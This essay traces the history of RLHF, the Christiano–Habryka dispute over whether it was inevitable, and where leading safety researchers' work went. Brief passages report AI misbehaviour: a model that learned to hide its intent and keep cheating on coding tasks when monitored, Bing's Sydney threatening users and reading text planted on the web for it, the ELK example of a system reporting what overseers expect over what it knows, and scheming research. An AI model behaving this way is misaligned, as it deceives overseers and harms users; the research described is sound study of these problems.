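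The hard part was getting contractors to judge as the researchers would. In 2019, when the choice was among four answers, two of the researchers picked the same one about 60 per cent of the time, while a researcher and a contractor agreed less than half the time. Guessing would have produced 25 per cent agreement. In 2020, when the choice was between two summaries, contractors agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other.

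The researchers achieved this through ordinary management. They compared many summaries themselves before writing the instructions. New contractors did paid training and had to pass a test of speed and agreement. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes video calls, and dismissed the people who did worst. Contractors had to write down what they thought a summary meant before seeing the original post, so they would notice if the summary was unclear on its own.

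All this was expensive. Stiennon and colleagues said their training set took "thousands of labeler hours", plus a lot of their own time. If that meant 5,000 hours at $20 an hour (both figures are guesses), the contractors' bill would have been $100,000. A doctoral student couldn't have paid that without a large grant.

Stiennon and colleagues would have liked to spend the same amount of labour on well-written example summaries and train a model to imitate them, but they decided this would cost too much, even for OpenAI. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from learning preferences and how much from thousands of hours of careful human work. Christiano himself later argued that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF for making a product useful.

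OpenAI published all 64,832 comparisons, so a university group that wanted to study summaries after September 2020 could skip the most expensive stage. The amount of labelling rose again for InstructGPT. OpenAI paid about 40 contractors to rank several answers instead of making single choices, which gave it many more comparisons each time someone read a prompt. Ranking four answers gives six pairs to compare and ranking nine gives 36, so the 33,000 prompts produced somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

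### Christiano's mistake about size

Language was also why the researchers wanted RLHF to work at all, because amplification and debate depend on models that can discuss a question. In March 2019 Irving told the Future of Life Institute that his team was trying to move its machine-learning debate experiments from images to language. He didn't expect models to hold long debates yet, but thought a shallow version might work, in which one model answers a question and another points to the word or phrase that is wrong.

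Christiano has since said that he expected debate and decomposition (splitting questions into parts) to start giving interesting results with models the size of "curie", and that he "was off by about 2 orders of magnitude". Curie was the second-largest of the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered to customers. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) gives its size as about 6.7 billion parameters, the same as the larger summarising model. A model a hundred times that size would have 670 billion parameters, nearly four times as many as the full GPT-3. Christiano didn't say whether he meant parameters or the computing used in training, but OpenAI trained the GPT-3 models on similar amounts of text, so both measures give a similar estimate.

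An experiment in the same paper suggests how much a model's size can matter. The researchers tested how often GPT-3 models of four sizes could use written feedback to remove offensive words from a sentence. The models with about 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters succeeded about 1 per cent of the time, Curie 8.7 per cent and the full GPT-3 38.5 per cent. This task is much easier than judging an argument, but an assistant or debater that can't act on a plain correction is of little use to the person it is meant to help.

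If Christiano's later estimate is right, nobody could have tested amplification or debate properly with language models in 2018, at OpenAI or anywhere else. GPT-2 was far too small, and even GPT-3 fell short. The mediocre book summaries GPT-3 produced in 2021 are consistent with that estimate. A conclusive test of either method needed a larger model than any OpenAI had while Christiano, Irving and Amodei were there.

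The estimate also implies that some of the early work could have waited. Christiano called this the most compelling argument against the value of his own research. He wrote that most of what followed RLHF didn't work well on GPT-3, so people could have postponed it and spent the time on methods better suited to small models. This reduces the credit that either the researchers or OpenAI can claim for the speed-up.

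The argument is strongest against the 2018 puzzles and the debates about handwritten digits, because neither involved language. It is weak against the debates between people, because they needed no model. It is weaker still against RLHF, because human feedback clearly improved a 774-million-parameter model at simple writing tasks and a 1.3-billion-parameter model at summarizing.

The failures of 2019 were also useful. Stiennon and colleagues changed how they collected judgements because of them, and Ouyang and colleagues followed the method of both earlier papers. A team that began in 2021 would have had a better model, but it would probably have spent its first year learning that contractors reward copying and that a single bug can ruin a run. The early start plausibly saved about a year when RLHF became commercially important, even though the work began three or four years before InstructGPT.

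Christiano's criticism of himself relies partly on hindsight. In 2018 nobody knew how large a model would have to be, and he could only find out by trying. OpenAI was a good place to do that because it kept producing larger models.

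## Would other laboratories have trained language models on human feedback anyway?

OpenAI had large language models first, but by 2021 Google and DeepMind had them too, and either could have trained one on human feedback. In late January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, began arguing about whether they would have done so without OpenAI. Christiano had defended his early work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, and Habryka challenged him in the comments.

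In a debate about blame for RLHF, Habryka thought that ChatGPT had set off a race between Microsoft and Google, and that ChatGPT owed most of its success to RLHF. Credit and blame both depend on how much later the method would otherwise have been developed, which is unknown.

### The dispute of 2023

Christiano wrote that RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later". He had worked on it before it mattered commercially, and he expected companies would have developed it once it did. He still thought it was worth doing early, because researchers could then start sooner on the harder problems that RLHF leaves unsolved. He credited Schulman's team for ChatGPT in particular. Christiano thought Schulman would have built RLHF or something equally good, because Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success.

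He also guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent in those years and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is about four days. But neither is an estimate of how much later RLHF would have been developed without him. A method can arrive two years early and still bring powerful AI forward by only a few days if companies have other ways to improve their models.

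Habryka replied that RLHF was "approximately the only difference" between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that a year and a half had passed between the two. In that time, he said, no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which he didn't count because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. He wanted to see RLHF teams at organisations that Christiano had not influenced.

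Habryka didn't accept Schulman as a substitute either. He guessed that Schulman, who also cared about safety, would have dropped RLHF if somebody had argued forcefully that it removed an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Schulman's record fits both descriptions, since he co-wrote *Concrete Problems* but was best known for general-purpose learning algorithms. Either way, his team was at OpenAI, so it could not have done this work if the company had never existed.

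Habryka also accused the RLHF researchers of changing their story. He recalled them telling him, in the two years before ChatGPT, that the work might well not happen without them, and now they were saying that it would have happened anyway. He admitted that he might be misremembering Christiano's part. Christiano answered that he had never believed RLHF would fail to appear. Both claims can be true if the researchers sped up RLHF, but the importance of their contribution then depends on how much sooner it arrived. The two men exchanged estimates of the effect of ChatGPT's release, not of RLHF. Christiano thought the release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka thought eight to 16.

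OpenAI announced GPT-3 in mid-2020 and released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost two and a half years later and a year longer than Habryka said. His figure is closer to the time between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, which appeared in early 2022. The extra year seems to help his argument by giving rivals more time to act, but they couldn't retrain GPT-3, so each could start only when it had a comparable model of its own. He was also wrong that Anthropic was the only rival to have used RLHF, because DeepMind described two language systems trained with it before ChatGPT came out.

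### Could imitation have replaced RLHF?

Much of the disagreement was about what a company could have achieved without RLHF. Christiano thought that a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have caused nearly as much of a sensation as ChatGPT. ChatGPT was easy to use, and the public had not noticed how much language models had improved. As evidence he cited comparisons between two earlier OpenAI models, the first trained to imitate answers that reviewers rated highly and the second trained with full RLHF. He considered the improvement real but modest.

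Habryka expected imitation to be much more laborious, because somebody has to write or find the good conversations. He also thought it gave a company less control over what its chatbot says about controversial subjects, which had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. In February 2023 he saw an apparent test in Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft had released in its search engine Bing, which insulted and threatened some of its users. Another commenter had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, the next best method had produced a chatbot no company could sell.

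Even if the guess was right and Sydney had no RLHF, it is weak evidence. Other commenters replied that Microsoft had trained it badly, since earlier models without RLHF didn't repeat themselves as Sydney did. Sydney also searched the web, and some users planted text there for it to find. A fair test would compare two chatbots built from the same model with equal care, one with RLHF and one without.

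Christiano's claim about imitation is hard to reconcile with his claim that RLHF was inevitable. A company with a cheaper method that works nearly as well has little reason to pay for the harder one. He conceded that the most likely world without RLHF is one where cruder alternatives work just as well. In that world RLHF could take a long time to arrive, but the delay would do little harm. Habryka's argument has the opposite problem, because if RLHF made the difference between a product and a failure, every company with a chatbot to sell had a strong reason to find it.

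Habryka's best answer is that companies overlook valuable things for years. He says Christiano once argued that a lack of RLHF could not be holding back products, because capability researchers would otherwise have been working on it already. Habryka thought ChatGPT had proved this wrong. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, an outsider's reaction soon after OpenAI published InstructGPT, gives him some support. It recommends the work even to people who care only about capabilities, because of how the smallest model did against GPT-3. If people still needed to be told in 2022 that the work was useful for capabilities, the commercial value of RLHF can't have been obvious in 2019.

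### University work on translation, summaries and chat

Researchers in machine translation had their own reasons to learn from human judgements. A bilingual person can rate a translation much faster than they can write one. In July 2017, a month after the preference paper, *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) described translation as a natural problem for "reinforcement learning from human feedback", the phrase that now names the method. The three researchers, at the University of Maryland, didn't cite the preference paper, which had probably come out too late to influence them.

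Nguyen and colleagues trained their translation system on simulated human ratings. A program scored each translation by comparing it with one written by a person, then distorted the score to imitate a human judge. It could round the score to a few grades, make it harsher or kinder, or add random variation, which the researchers fitted to real judgements of 7,200 sentences. Training on undistorted scores improved German-to-English translation by 2.8 points on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation. The gain shrank by about 30 per cent when the scores varied as much as those of real judges. Training still helped somewhat when the only possible scores were 0 and 1.

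Their system learned directly from the scores, so it had no reward model to predict scores when judges were unavailable. Their work shows that an unconnected group had the goal and half of the method in 2017. They also included a picture of the five-star rating button that Facebook put under its translations, as an example of feedback that a company could collect for free.

Julia Kreutzer and colleagues tried to improve a shopping site's translations using 148,000 free star ratings from its users, covering about 70,000 product titles, but the attempt failed. They suspected that the ratings were unreliable. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, at Heidelberg, therefore collected far fewer judgements under better conditions for *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018). University students who knew both German and English judged 800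 translated sentences from TED talks. Sixteen of them gave marks out of five, and another 14 chose the better of two translations.

The researchers then trained a reward model on these judgements and used it to train the translator. When the judgements were paired choices, this was RLHF in the strict sense, applied to text and using feedback from real people, 16 months before Ziegler and colleagues published their first results with GPT-2.

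| How the translator learned | BLEU on TED talks |
|---|---|
| No feedback | 27.0 |
| Directly from the students' marks | 27.5 |
| From a reward model trained on the students' choices between pairs | 27.8 |
| From a reward model trained on the students' marks | 28.1 |
| From unlimited simulated feedback without errors | 32.5 |

The reward model roughly doubled the benefit of the marks, because it could score translations that no student had seen. Marks also worked better than choices between pairs, though Christiano and colleagues had found the reverse with simulated robots. The students agreed with one another about equally often under both systems. But their marks became more consistent once Kreutzer and colleagues had corrected for harsh and generous markers, and no similar correction exists for choices.

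Kreutzer and colleagues shared no staff with OpenAI, and a German public research grant helped pay for their work. But they had read the preference paper and took from it the formula that turns choices into rewards, so their version using pairwise comparisons isn't an independent rediscovery. Their more successful version, which used ratings, relied less on that paper. It continued their own experiments with simulated feedback and could draw on TAMER, so it would probably have appeared in about the same form if OpenAI had never existed.

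Teaching materials usually leave this work out. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* lists the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues as the first use of RLHF on language models. That is correct if "language model" means a general-purpose system trained to predict text. A translation system performs only one task, whereas the later products depended on a model that could attempt almost anything a user asked.

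Two more university groups published in 2019. Florian Böhm and colleagues trained a reward model on 2,500 human ratings of news summaries and used it to train a summariser. They published about two weeks before Ziegler and colleagues released their own summarisation results. Natasha Jaques and colleagues, at MIT and Google, trained chatbots on signals that people give without being asked, such as how positive their replies sound or how long they keep talking. Jaques's influence on OpenAI is clearer than its influence on her, because the penalty that kept GPT-2 writing normal English came from her work.

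Academic research on the subject was nevertheless limited. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) describes how best to learn from real people's feedback as surprisingly little studied. It also criticizes OpenAI's papers for recommending comparisons without testing whether people make them reliably. This is a little harsh on Stiennon and colleagues, who had published how often their contractors agreed. Still, three years after the preference paper, outside researchers did not think they were competing with many others.

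One likely reason for the slow progress is that translation systems already had plenty of human translations to imitate. In the Heidelberg experiment, ordinary training on about 153,000 translated sentences from TED talks improved the score by up to seven points, while the students' marks improved it by 1.1. Human feedback is most useful when no such collection exists, as with a request for advice or a story, and few academics had a model that could handle those requests.

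### Google, DeepMind and Anthropic

Google is the closest example of what a large laboratory would have done without the five researchers, since the three it had employed had left by the end of 2018. In May 2021 Google announced LaMDA, a chatbot whose largest version had 137 billion parameters. It published the details in January 2022, the same month OpenAI announced InstructGPT.

Google paid people to label whether LaMDA's replies were sensible, specific, interesting and safe. It then trained the model on those labels to write replies and to predict how people would label them. For each user message, LaMDA produced several possible replies, discarded those it predicted to be unsafe and chose the best of the rest. The training was supervised, meaning the model learned from labelled examples rather than by trial and error.

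Google had a large model, human judgements, and a network that predicted those judgements and was nearly a reward model. But it didn't train LaMDA by reinforcement learning to earn better predicted labels. Christiano could fairly say that a company this close would soon have done so, since its staff knew reinforcement learning as well as anybody. Habryka could reply that Google had everything it needed, could read OpenAI's papers from 2019 and 2020, and still didn't do it. Both readings are reasonable, but the second is harder to dismiss because it describes what Google did.

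DeepMind did train language models on human feedback. In March 2022 it described GopherCite, a version of its 280-billion-parameter model Gopher that answers factual questions and supports each answer with a quotation. DeepMind trained it with RLHF, using people's choices between pairs of answers. In September, two months before ChatGPT, it followed with Sparrow, a chatbot trained to follow 23 rules, such as not pretending to be human. DeepMind asked people to choose the best of several replies. It also asked them to try to trick Sparrow into breaking a rule, and they succeeded in 8 per cent of conversations.

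DeepMind had announced Gopher only three months before GopherCite, which suggests that DeepMind's main obstacle had been the lack of a suitable model. GopherCite's learning algorithm also came from outside OpenAI. It was a form of actor-critic learning that DeepMind researchers had helped to introduce in 2016 and that Nguyen and colleagues had already adapted to translation. OpenAI's papers on language used a different algorithm, which Schulman and colleagues had developed there in 2017.

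Irving, however, was an author of both papers, and he brought to DeepMind his experience from OpenAI's first RLHF project with a language model. Leike, who had led DeepMind's earlier work on reward models, had co-written the preference paper with Christiano. Habryka asked for a team that Christiano had not influenced, and neither system came from one.

Anthropic is an even clearer case, and Habryka was right not to count it as independent. In April 2022 it described an assistant with up to 52 billion parameters, trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Olah, Amodei and Tom Brown were among the paper's authors, and Amodei and Brown had also co-written the 2017 preference paper.

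*Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023) names ChatGPT, Sparrow and Anthropic's Claude as the applications that brought the method to public attention. Each came from a company that had employed at least one of the five researchers.

| Work | Judgements from people | Did a learned reward train the model? | Connection to the five or OpenAI |
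|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2017 | None; a program simulated them | No | Independent |
| Kreutzer and colleagues, 2018 | Marks and choices for 800 translations | Yes | No shared staff; borrowed a formula from the preference paper |
| Böhm and colleagues, 2019 | 2,500 ratings of summaries | Yes | No shared staff |
| Jaques and colleagues, 2019 | Signals from ordinary conversation | No; the researchers defined the reward | No shared staff; OpenAI borrowed from Jaques |
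| LaMDA, Google, 2021–2022 | Labels for replies | No; predicted labels were used to select replies | None of the five took part |
| GopherCite and Sparrow, DeepMind, 2022 | Choices between answers | Yes | Linked by staff: Irving |
| Assistant, Anthropic, 2022 | Choices between replies | Yes | Linked by staff: Amodei, Olah and Brown |

The record supports Christiano's view for small, single-task systems and Habryka's for large, general ones. By 2019, unconnected groups had trained translation and summarisation models on learned rewards. But every team in the table that used learned rewards to train a large general model included someone who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI.

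That pattern is weaker evidence than it appears. A company that wanted to use RLHF would try to hire someone who had done it before, and the field was so small that most such people had worked with Christiano. Irving's presence at DeepMind doesn't show that DeepMind would have failed without him. After 2019, it was also almost impossible to observe a team succeeding independently, because any competent team would have read OpenAI's papers first. Google's decision to stop at selecting replies is better evidence of a delay, but it is a single case.

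### An estimate of the delay

Researchers in Heidelberg first used a learned reward on text in 2018, and OpenAI's absence would have made no difference to that. A general model that follows written instructions, as InstructGPT did in early 2022, is a more useful milestone because it led to the products. Without OpenAI, its date would have depended on when someone else had a large enough model and how long they then took to train it on human feedback.

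Google had invented the Transformer and built T5, so it already had evidence that large language models were possible. OpenAI showed that very large ones were worth the money. LaMDA came a year after GPT-3, but Google built it after seeing GPT-2 and may have hurried as a result. It is reasonable to assume that without OpenAI, a model comparable to GPT-3 would have appeared one to two years after GPT-3 did, between mid-2021 and mid-2022.

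The second stage took OpenAI about 18 months, from GPT-3 to InstructGPT. DeepMind released GopherCite three months after announcing Gopher, but it had had Gopher for some time by then, and GopherCite only answered factual questions. If Christiano, Irving and Amodei had worked on RLHF elsewhere, they could have practised on smaller models while they waited, so six to 18 months seems a fair estimate. If none of the five had gone into AI safety, a company would have had to combine the academic work with its own chatbot, and 18 to 36 months is more realistic.

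| | Suitable model | Time to train it on feedback | Arrival | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Mid-2020 | About 18 months | Early 2022 | None |
| No OpenAI; the five work elsewhere | Mid-2021 to mid-2022 | 6 to 18 months | Early 2022 to early 2024 | 0 to 2 years |
| No OpenAI; none of the five in AI safety | Mid-2021 to mid-2022 | 18 to 36 months | Early 2023 to mid-2025 | 1 to 3½ years |

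Without OpenAI, the delay would have been between zero and two years, with about one year as the best guess. There would have been no delay only if everything had gone well, including Christiano and Irving joining a laboratory that let them use its largest model. Nearly all of the delay would have come from waiting for that model rather than for the method.

The assumption about Google is the weakest part of the estimate. In his exchange with Habryka, Christiano listed Google's early decision not to scale up language models aggressively among the events that shaped investment in AI. If Google had faced no competitor and stayed cautious for longer, a GPT-3-sized model might have come three or four years later than it did. RLHF would then have been delayed too, wherever the five researchers worked.

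## Did the research follow the people or stay at OpenAI?

All five researchers eventually left OpenAI, and what happened to their research afterward partly tests these estimates. A line of research that depended on its author should have continued at the author's next employer and faded at OpenAI, while one that depended on OpenAI should have continued there under somebody else. Research can also continue in both places, because anyone can build on published work.

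The researchers chose when to leave OpenAI, and they mostly went where they could do the work they wanted. Because these moves were not random, the research may look more portable than it was.

### Olah at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Olah is the clearest case because he has worked on the same subject, interpretability, at three companies. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei described him as one of the first people to attempt a truly systematic programme for understanding all the parts of a neural network. Olah also coined the programme's usual name, mechanistic interpretability.

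| Employer | Main results | Networks | Some of his collaborators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, until 2018 | DeepDream; pictures of what single neurons respond to | GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google | Alexander Mordvintsev, Mike Tyka, Ludwig Schubert, Shan Carter |
| OpenAI, 2018–2020 | Activation atlases; circuits in image networks; neurons that respond to a concept in both pictures and words | GoogLeNet; OpenAI's CLIP | Schubert, Carter, Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh |
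| Anthropic, since 2021 | Copying mechanisms; superposition; millions of features in a commercial model; circuits in language models | Tiny test models; Claude 3 Sonnet; Claude 3.5 Haiku | Nelson Elhage, Catherine Olsson, Adly Templeton, Jack Lindsey |

Olah, Mordvintsev and Tyka released DeepDream at Google in 2015. It alters a photograph to strengthen whatever patterns an image network detects in it, so that clouds turn into dogs. Two years later, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used a similar method to study single neurons. They started with random noise and gradually adjusted the pixels to make one neuron respond as strongly as possible. The resulting picture, perhaps of fur or a wheel, is a clue to what the neuron detects.

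Olah went on studying the same network, GoogLeNet, at OpenAI. It dates from 2014 and has about seven million parameters, so he needed neither OpenAI's models nor much of its computing power. His colleagues Schubert and Carter also moved to OpenAI. In 2019 Olah published the activation atlas, a map of what a network's neurons detect in combination, with four co-authors, two of whom were still at Google.

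Olah's main advance at OpenAI was to explain how neurons work together. The neuron that detects cars, for example, combines signs of wheels in the lower part of the image with other visual signals. Olah and his colleagues called such a group of connected neurons a circuit. OpenAI's own models mattered to this work only at the end, when the team studied CLIP, a network that matches pictures to captions. They found a neuron in it that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and his written name. They published this in March 2021, after Olah had left OpenAI.

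When Olah and Amodei founded Anthropic, they turned to language models. In 2021 Olah's new group studied models with no more than two layers and found a mechanism for copying. If "Olah" came after "Chris" earlier in a text, the mechanism makes the model more likely to predict "Olah" the next time "Chris" appears. But most neurons in larger language models responded to many unrelated words and concepts. The researchers called this superposition, and it delayed their work for some time.

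A small example shows why a network might do this. Suppose it has two neurons and three concepts to represent. It can give each concept a direction, 120 degrees from the other two, on a plane whose axes are the two neurons. When only one concept is present, a reading along its direction gives 1, and a reading along either of the others gives cos 120°, which is −0.5. The network can treat negative readings as zero, so it recovers the right concept. If two concepts appear together, the reading for each is only 0.5, but that seldom matters when most concepts are rare. The network has stored three concepts in two neurons, so someone who looks at one neuron at a time sees a mixture of concepts.

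Anthropic's solution was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity of the neurons as a combination of a few items, called features, from a much longer list. In 2023 its researchers found more than 4,000 features in a layer of 512 neurons, and a year later they found over 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One represents hedging or hesitation, and another kinds of music that express discontent. When they strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be 3 per cent or less.

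In 2025 the group traced circuits of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activates a feature for Texas, and that feature together with the one for "capital" activates Austin. This is the same sort of explanation as the one for the car detector five years earlier, but for a different kind of network. To test whether such tools are useful, one team gave a model a hidden flaw and several others tried to find it. Some of the successful teams used interpretability. Anthropic wants these methods to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027.

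Interpretability research clearly followed Olah, and his move from Google to OpenAI seems to have changed it least. He took the questions and several colleagues with him, and he could download the network he studied. Google would probably have got much the same work if he had stayed. Anthropic contributed more, because its founders made interpretability central to the company's direction and let Olah's group study models that outsiders couldn't open. OpenAI had GPT-3 in 2020, but Olah's published work there was still on image networks, so access to a language model wasn't enough by itself to change what he studied.

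Other people could do some of this too. By Amodei's own account, Anthropic discovered the use of sparse autoencoders in parallel with others. A small group led by Hoagy Cunningham published a similar result a few weeks before Anthropic did, using language models that anyone could download. The group had read Anthropic's work on superposition, so this wasn't an independent rediscovery. But it suggests that by 2023 Olah's contribution was more in having posed the problem than in being the only person able to solve it.

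### Christiano leaves his methods behind

Christiano's case looks different because he left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory and didn't take RLHF or the amplification experiments with him. That year he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, where he worked with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu on a problem they called eliciting latent knowledge.

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and the diamond's owners watch it through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The system may know the diamond is gone. But if people trained it by rewarding answers that looked right to them, it may have learned to describe what they would conclude from the camera, and so answer that the diamond is safe. The problem is how to train a system to report what it knows.

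This weakness of preference learning had already led Christiano to amplification, so he was still working on the same question after leaving OpenAI, though his methods stayed there. The theory needed no language model or labellers, so he could have worked on it at Oxford or MIRI in 2016, although he might not have seen the problem so clearly before spending four years training systems on human judgements.

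Research on the question later returned to OpenAI. In 2022 Collin Burns, Jacob Steinhardt and two colleagues at Berkeley published a way of finding what a language model treats as true without giving it any right answers. They searched the model's internal activity for a signal that behaves like a probability of truth. If the signal gives 80 per cent to a statement, for example, it should give 20 per cent to the opposite statement. Burns then joined OpenAI and led work there on a similar problem. OpenAI therefore funded research close to Christiano's after he had left, but it had to hire someone new to do it.

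Research on debates between people fared worse. Beth Barnes, who had run the experiments at OpenAI, went on to lead ARC's evaluations team. The team tested whether AI models had dangerous abilities and became a separate non-profit, METR, in 2023. In a forum comment, Irving wrote that later experiments on scalable oversight had been "too underpowered in various ways" to detect the obfuscated-arguments problem. He also thought Barnes had set a higher standard for success than some of the later work did. If he is right, the research suffered considerably when its people moved on, and OpenAI didn't replace them.

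Christiano left ARC for a time, becoming head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024, and returned as executive director in August 2026. ARC now takes a mathematical approach to finding mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave, which brings his work close to Olah's subject.

### Leike and Irving keep their subjects

Leike has changed employers twice since 2017 and kept working on the same problem each time. At DeepMind he worked on human feedback and on AI assistants that help people judge the work of AI systems. At OpenAI he supervised further work on such assistants. In 2022 William Saunders, Leike and colleagues trained models to write criticisms of summaries, and people who read the criticisms found about 50 per cent more flaws than people who didn't.

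When Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, he said his new team would work on scalable oversight, automating alignment research, and how well a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor, three subjects his team had also studied at OpenAI. Burns went to Anthropic as well. In 2025 both men helped write a paper on training a model with labels it generates itself, for use when people can't supply good ones. This is good evidence that the research could continue outside OpenAI, but much weaker evidence that Leike could have continued it alone.

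Irving has moved most often. He kept working on debate and related methods at DeepMind, at the UK AI Security Institute and now at Resolution, which he and his co-founders launched in 2026 as Sequent and renamed two weeks later.

His last move is a better test of whether research follows people than the others, because he didn't move for the research. He told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he left the institute because it was better for his partner to be back in the United States. He kept working on scalable oversight anyway, alongside complexity theory, learning theory and several other subjects.

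Resolution has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. That is more than five times what the funder gave OpenAI in 2017, and independent institutes at that time operated on far less. Irving's alternatives today are therefore a poor guide to those he had when he chose OpenAI.

### OpenAI after the early departures

Irving left OpenAI in about 2019, Amodei and Olah at the end of 2020, and Christiano a few weeks later. OpenAI's work on RLHF continued after they left. Christiano had taken over Irving's language-model team, and Ryan Lowe then led a separate team that used that team's method to build InstructGPT. When Christiano left, Leike took over the remaining group.

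However, OpenAI had to hire Leike from DeepMind, and Irving had left OpenAI for DeepMind. The two companies had swapped one specialist in human feedback for another. Each could replace the person it lost, but the total number of such specialists had not grown. The handover is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that OpenAI could have done without these researchers.

By 2022 the alignment team had two parts, as Leike explained in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. One worked on OpenAI's most capable models at the time, mainly GPT-4, and the other on problems that didn't exist yet. After ChatGPT succeeded, the first kind of work spread to other teams and became a project of probably more than a hundred people, perhaps several hundred. So by 2023 OpenAI no longer needed any of the five to keep RLHF going, because it had a product that depended on the method and enough revenue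 to pay for the work.

The second kind of work remained small. In July 2023 OpenAI renamed it Superalignment and put Leike and Sutskever in charge of about 20 people to solve superintelligence alignment within four years. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, check that it was trustworthy, and give it most of the remaining work.

The team's research went beyond the earlier work on amplification and debate. In one project, GPT-4 wrote an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2. Leike admitted that the explanations were generally not very good and that a single neuron was not quite the right thing to explain. But the process was automatic, so the team could measure whether larger models wrote better explanations. OpenAI had kept part of Olah's group and continued to research his subject. Cammarata and Goh, who had studied image networks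 with him, stayed at OpenAI and co-wrote the paper on GPT-2's neurons.

Burns's team studied how a person might supervise a system more capable than they are. The team divided sets of questions into easy ones, which a small model could answer, and hard ones, then looked for ways to make a large model do well on both. In results from December 2023, they used a model of about GPT-2's ability in place of the weak human supervisor and trained GPT-4 on its often mistaken answers. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed at roughly the level of GPT-3.5, which was better than its supervisor but worse than it could have done if trained on correct answers.

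This work shows that OpenAI was still producing new safety research three years after Amodei, Olah and Christiano had left. But because Leike was one of the five, it doesn't show that OpenAI could do so without them. The last of the five did not leave until May 2024.

### The end of Superalignment

When OpenAI announced the team, it promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date". Leike told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that this total included everything the company could already use plus everything it had ordered. He said the commitment increased OpenAI's spending on alignment far more than threefold. In his interview with AXRP, he said it was plausible that the commitment exceeded all other investments in alignment combined.

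The promise was less definite than the percentage suggests. It covered a fixed amount of computing, so its share of the total would shrink as OpenAI bought more. If the company's computing had doubled every year, 20 per cent of the 2023 amount would have been 2.5 per cent of the total by 2026. Leike also told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI had set the computing aside for the problem, not necessarily for his team. Another group that was good at running methods at large scale might have used much of it.

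Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, less than a year into their team's four-year plan, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products", after a long disagreement with its leaders about priorities. Leike also wrote that his team had at times struggled for computing power. People familiar with the team told reporters that it had never received close to the promised 20 per cent and that managers had refused its requests for chips.

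OpenAI could have kept to the wording of its commitment by supplying most of the computing later or to other teams. Outsiders can't check this without the company's figures. But a team whose requests for chips are refused can't plan large experiments, whatever OpenAI intended to supply in 2026. By Leike's account, OpenAI withheld some of the computing that had made it a good place for his kind of research.

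The episode also weakens one argument for crediting OpenAI with the early research. In 2018, Irving's team benefited from models and engineers that the rest of the company was already paying for. The Superalignment team asked for a large separate share of a resource that product teams also wanted. An employer can be generous in sharing its existing models and engineers and still refuse such a request.

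### OpenAI's safety research since then

OpenAI went on publishing, and a month after Leike left, its researchers reported using a sparse autoencoder to find 16 million features in GPT-4. Leike and Sutskever were still among the authors, so most of the work predated their departure. The method had become prominent through Anthropic's papers, so Olah's research was now influencing his former employer from outside.

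The work of 2025 is a better test. In March, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to read another's written reasoning and catch it cheating on programming tasks. When they penalised the second model for reasoning that mentioned cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and often went on cheating. In June another OpenAI group studied why a model that learns to give bad advice in one area can start behaving badly in others. They found internal features that resembled a badly behaved character, and they could detect the problem by monitoring those features. In September OpenAI and Apollo Research, an independent group that tests models for deception, reported on training that made models scheme less often.

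In 2026 Irving mentioned to 80,000 Hours a recent OpenAI paper on the opposite effect, in which training on good behaviour in some situations improves behaviour in others. He also described how OpenAI shapes a model's character. Although OpenAI and Anthropic had many of the same early researchers, OpenAI relies on many rules and tends to have the model defer to people, while Anthropic relies more on explaining values and has only a few fixed rules.

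None of the five worked at OpenAI in those years, so the company can evidently produce serious safety research without them. The newer work mostly uses OpenAI's advanced models to study faults those models already have, and it draws little on debate as Irving designed it. Work on RLHF and interpretability continued at OpenAI in some form, while work on the theory of debate moved elsewhere.

### What the moves can't separate

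Many colleagues moved together, which makes it difficult to tell a researcher's contribution from a team's. Tom Brown, a co-author of the preference paper, and Jared Kaplan, who had studied at OpenAI how language models improve with size, co-founded Anthropic. Schulman joined in August 2024 and left in February 2025. For those six months Anthropic employed three of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems*, as well as Leike and Brown.

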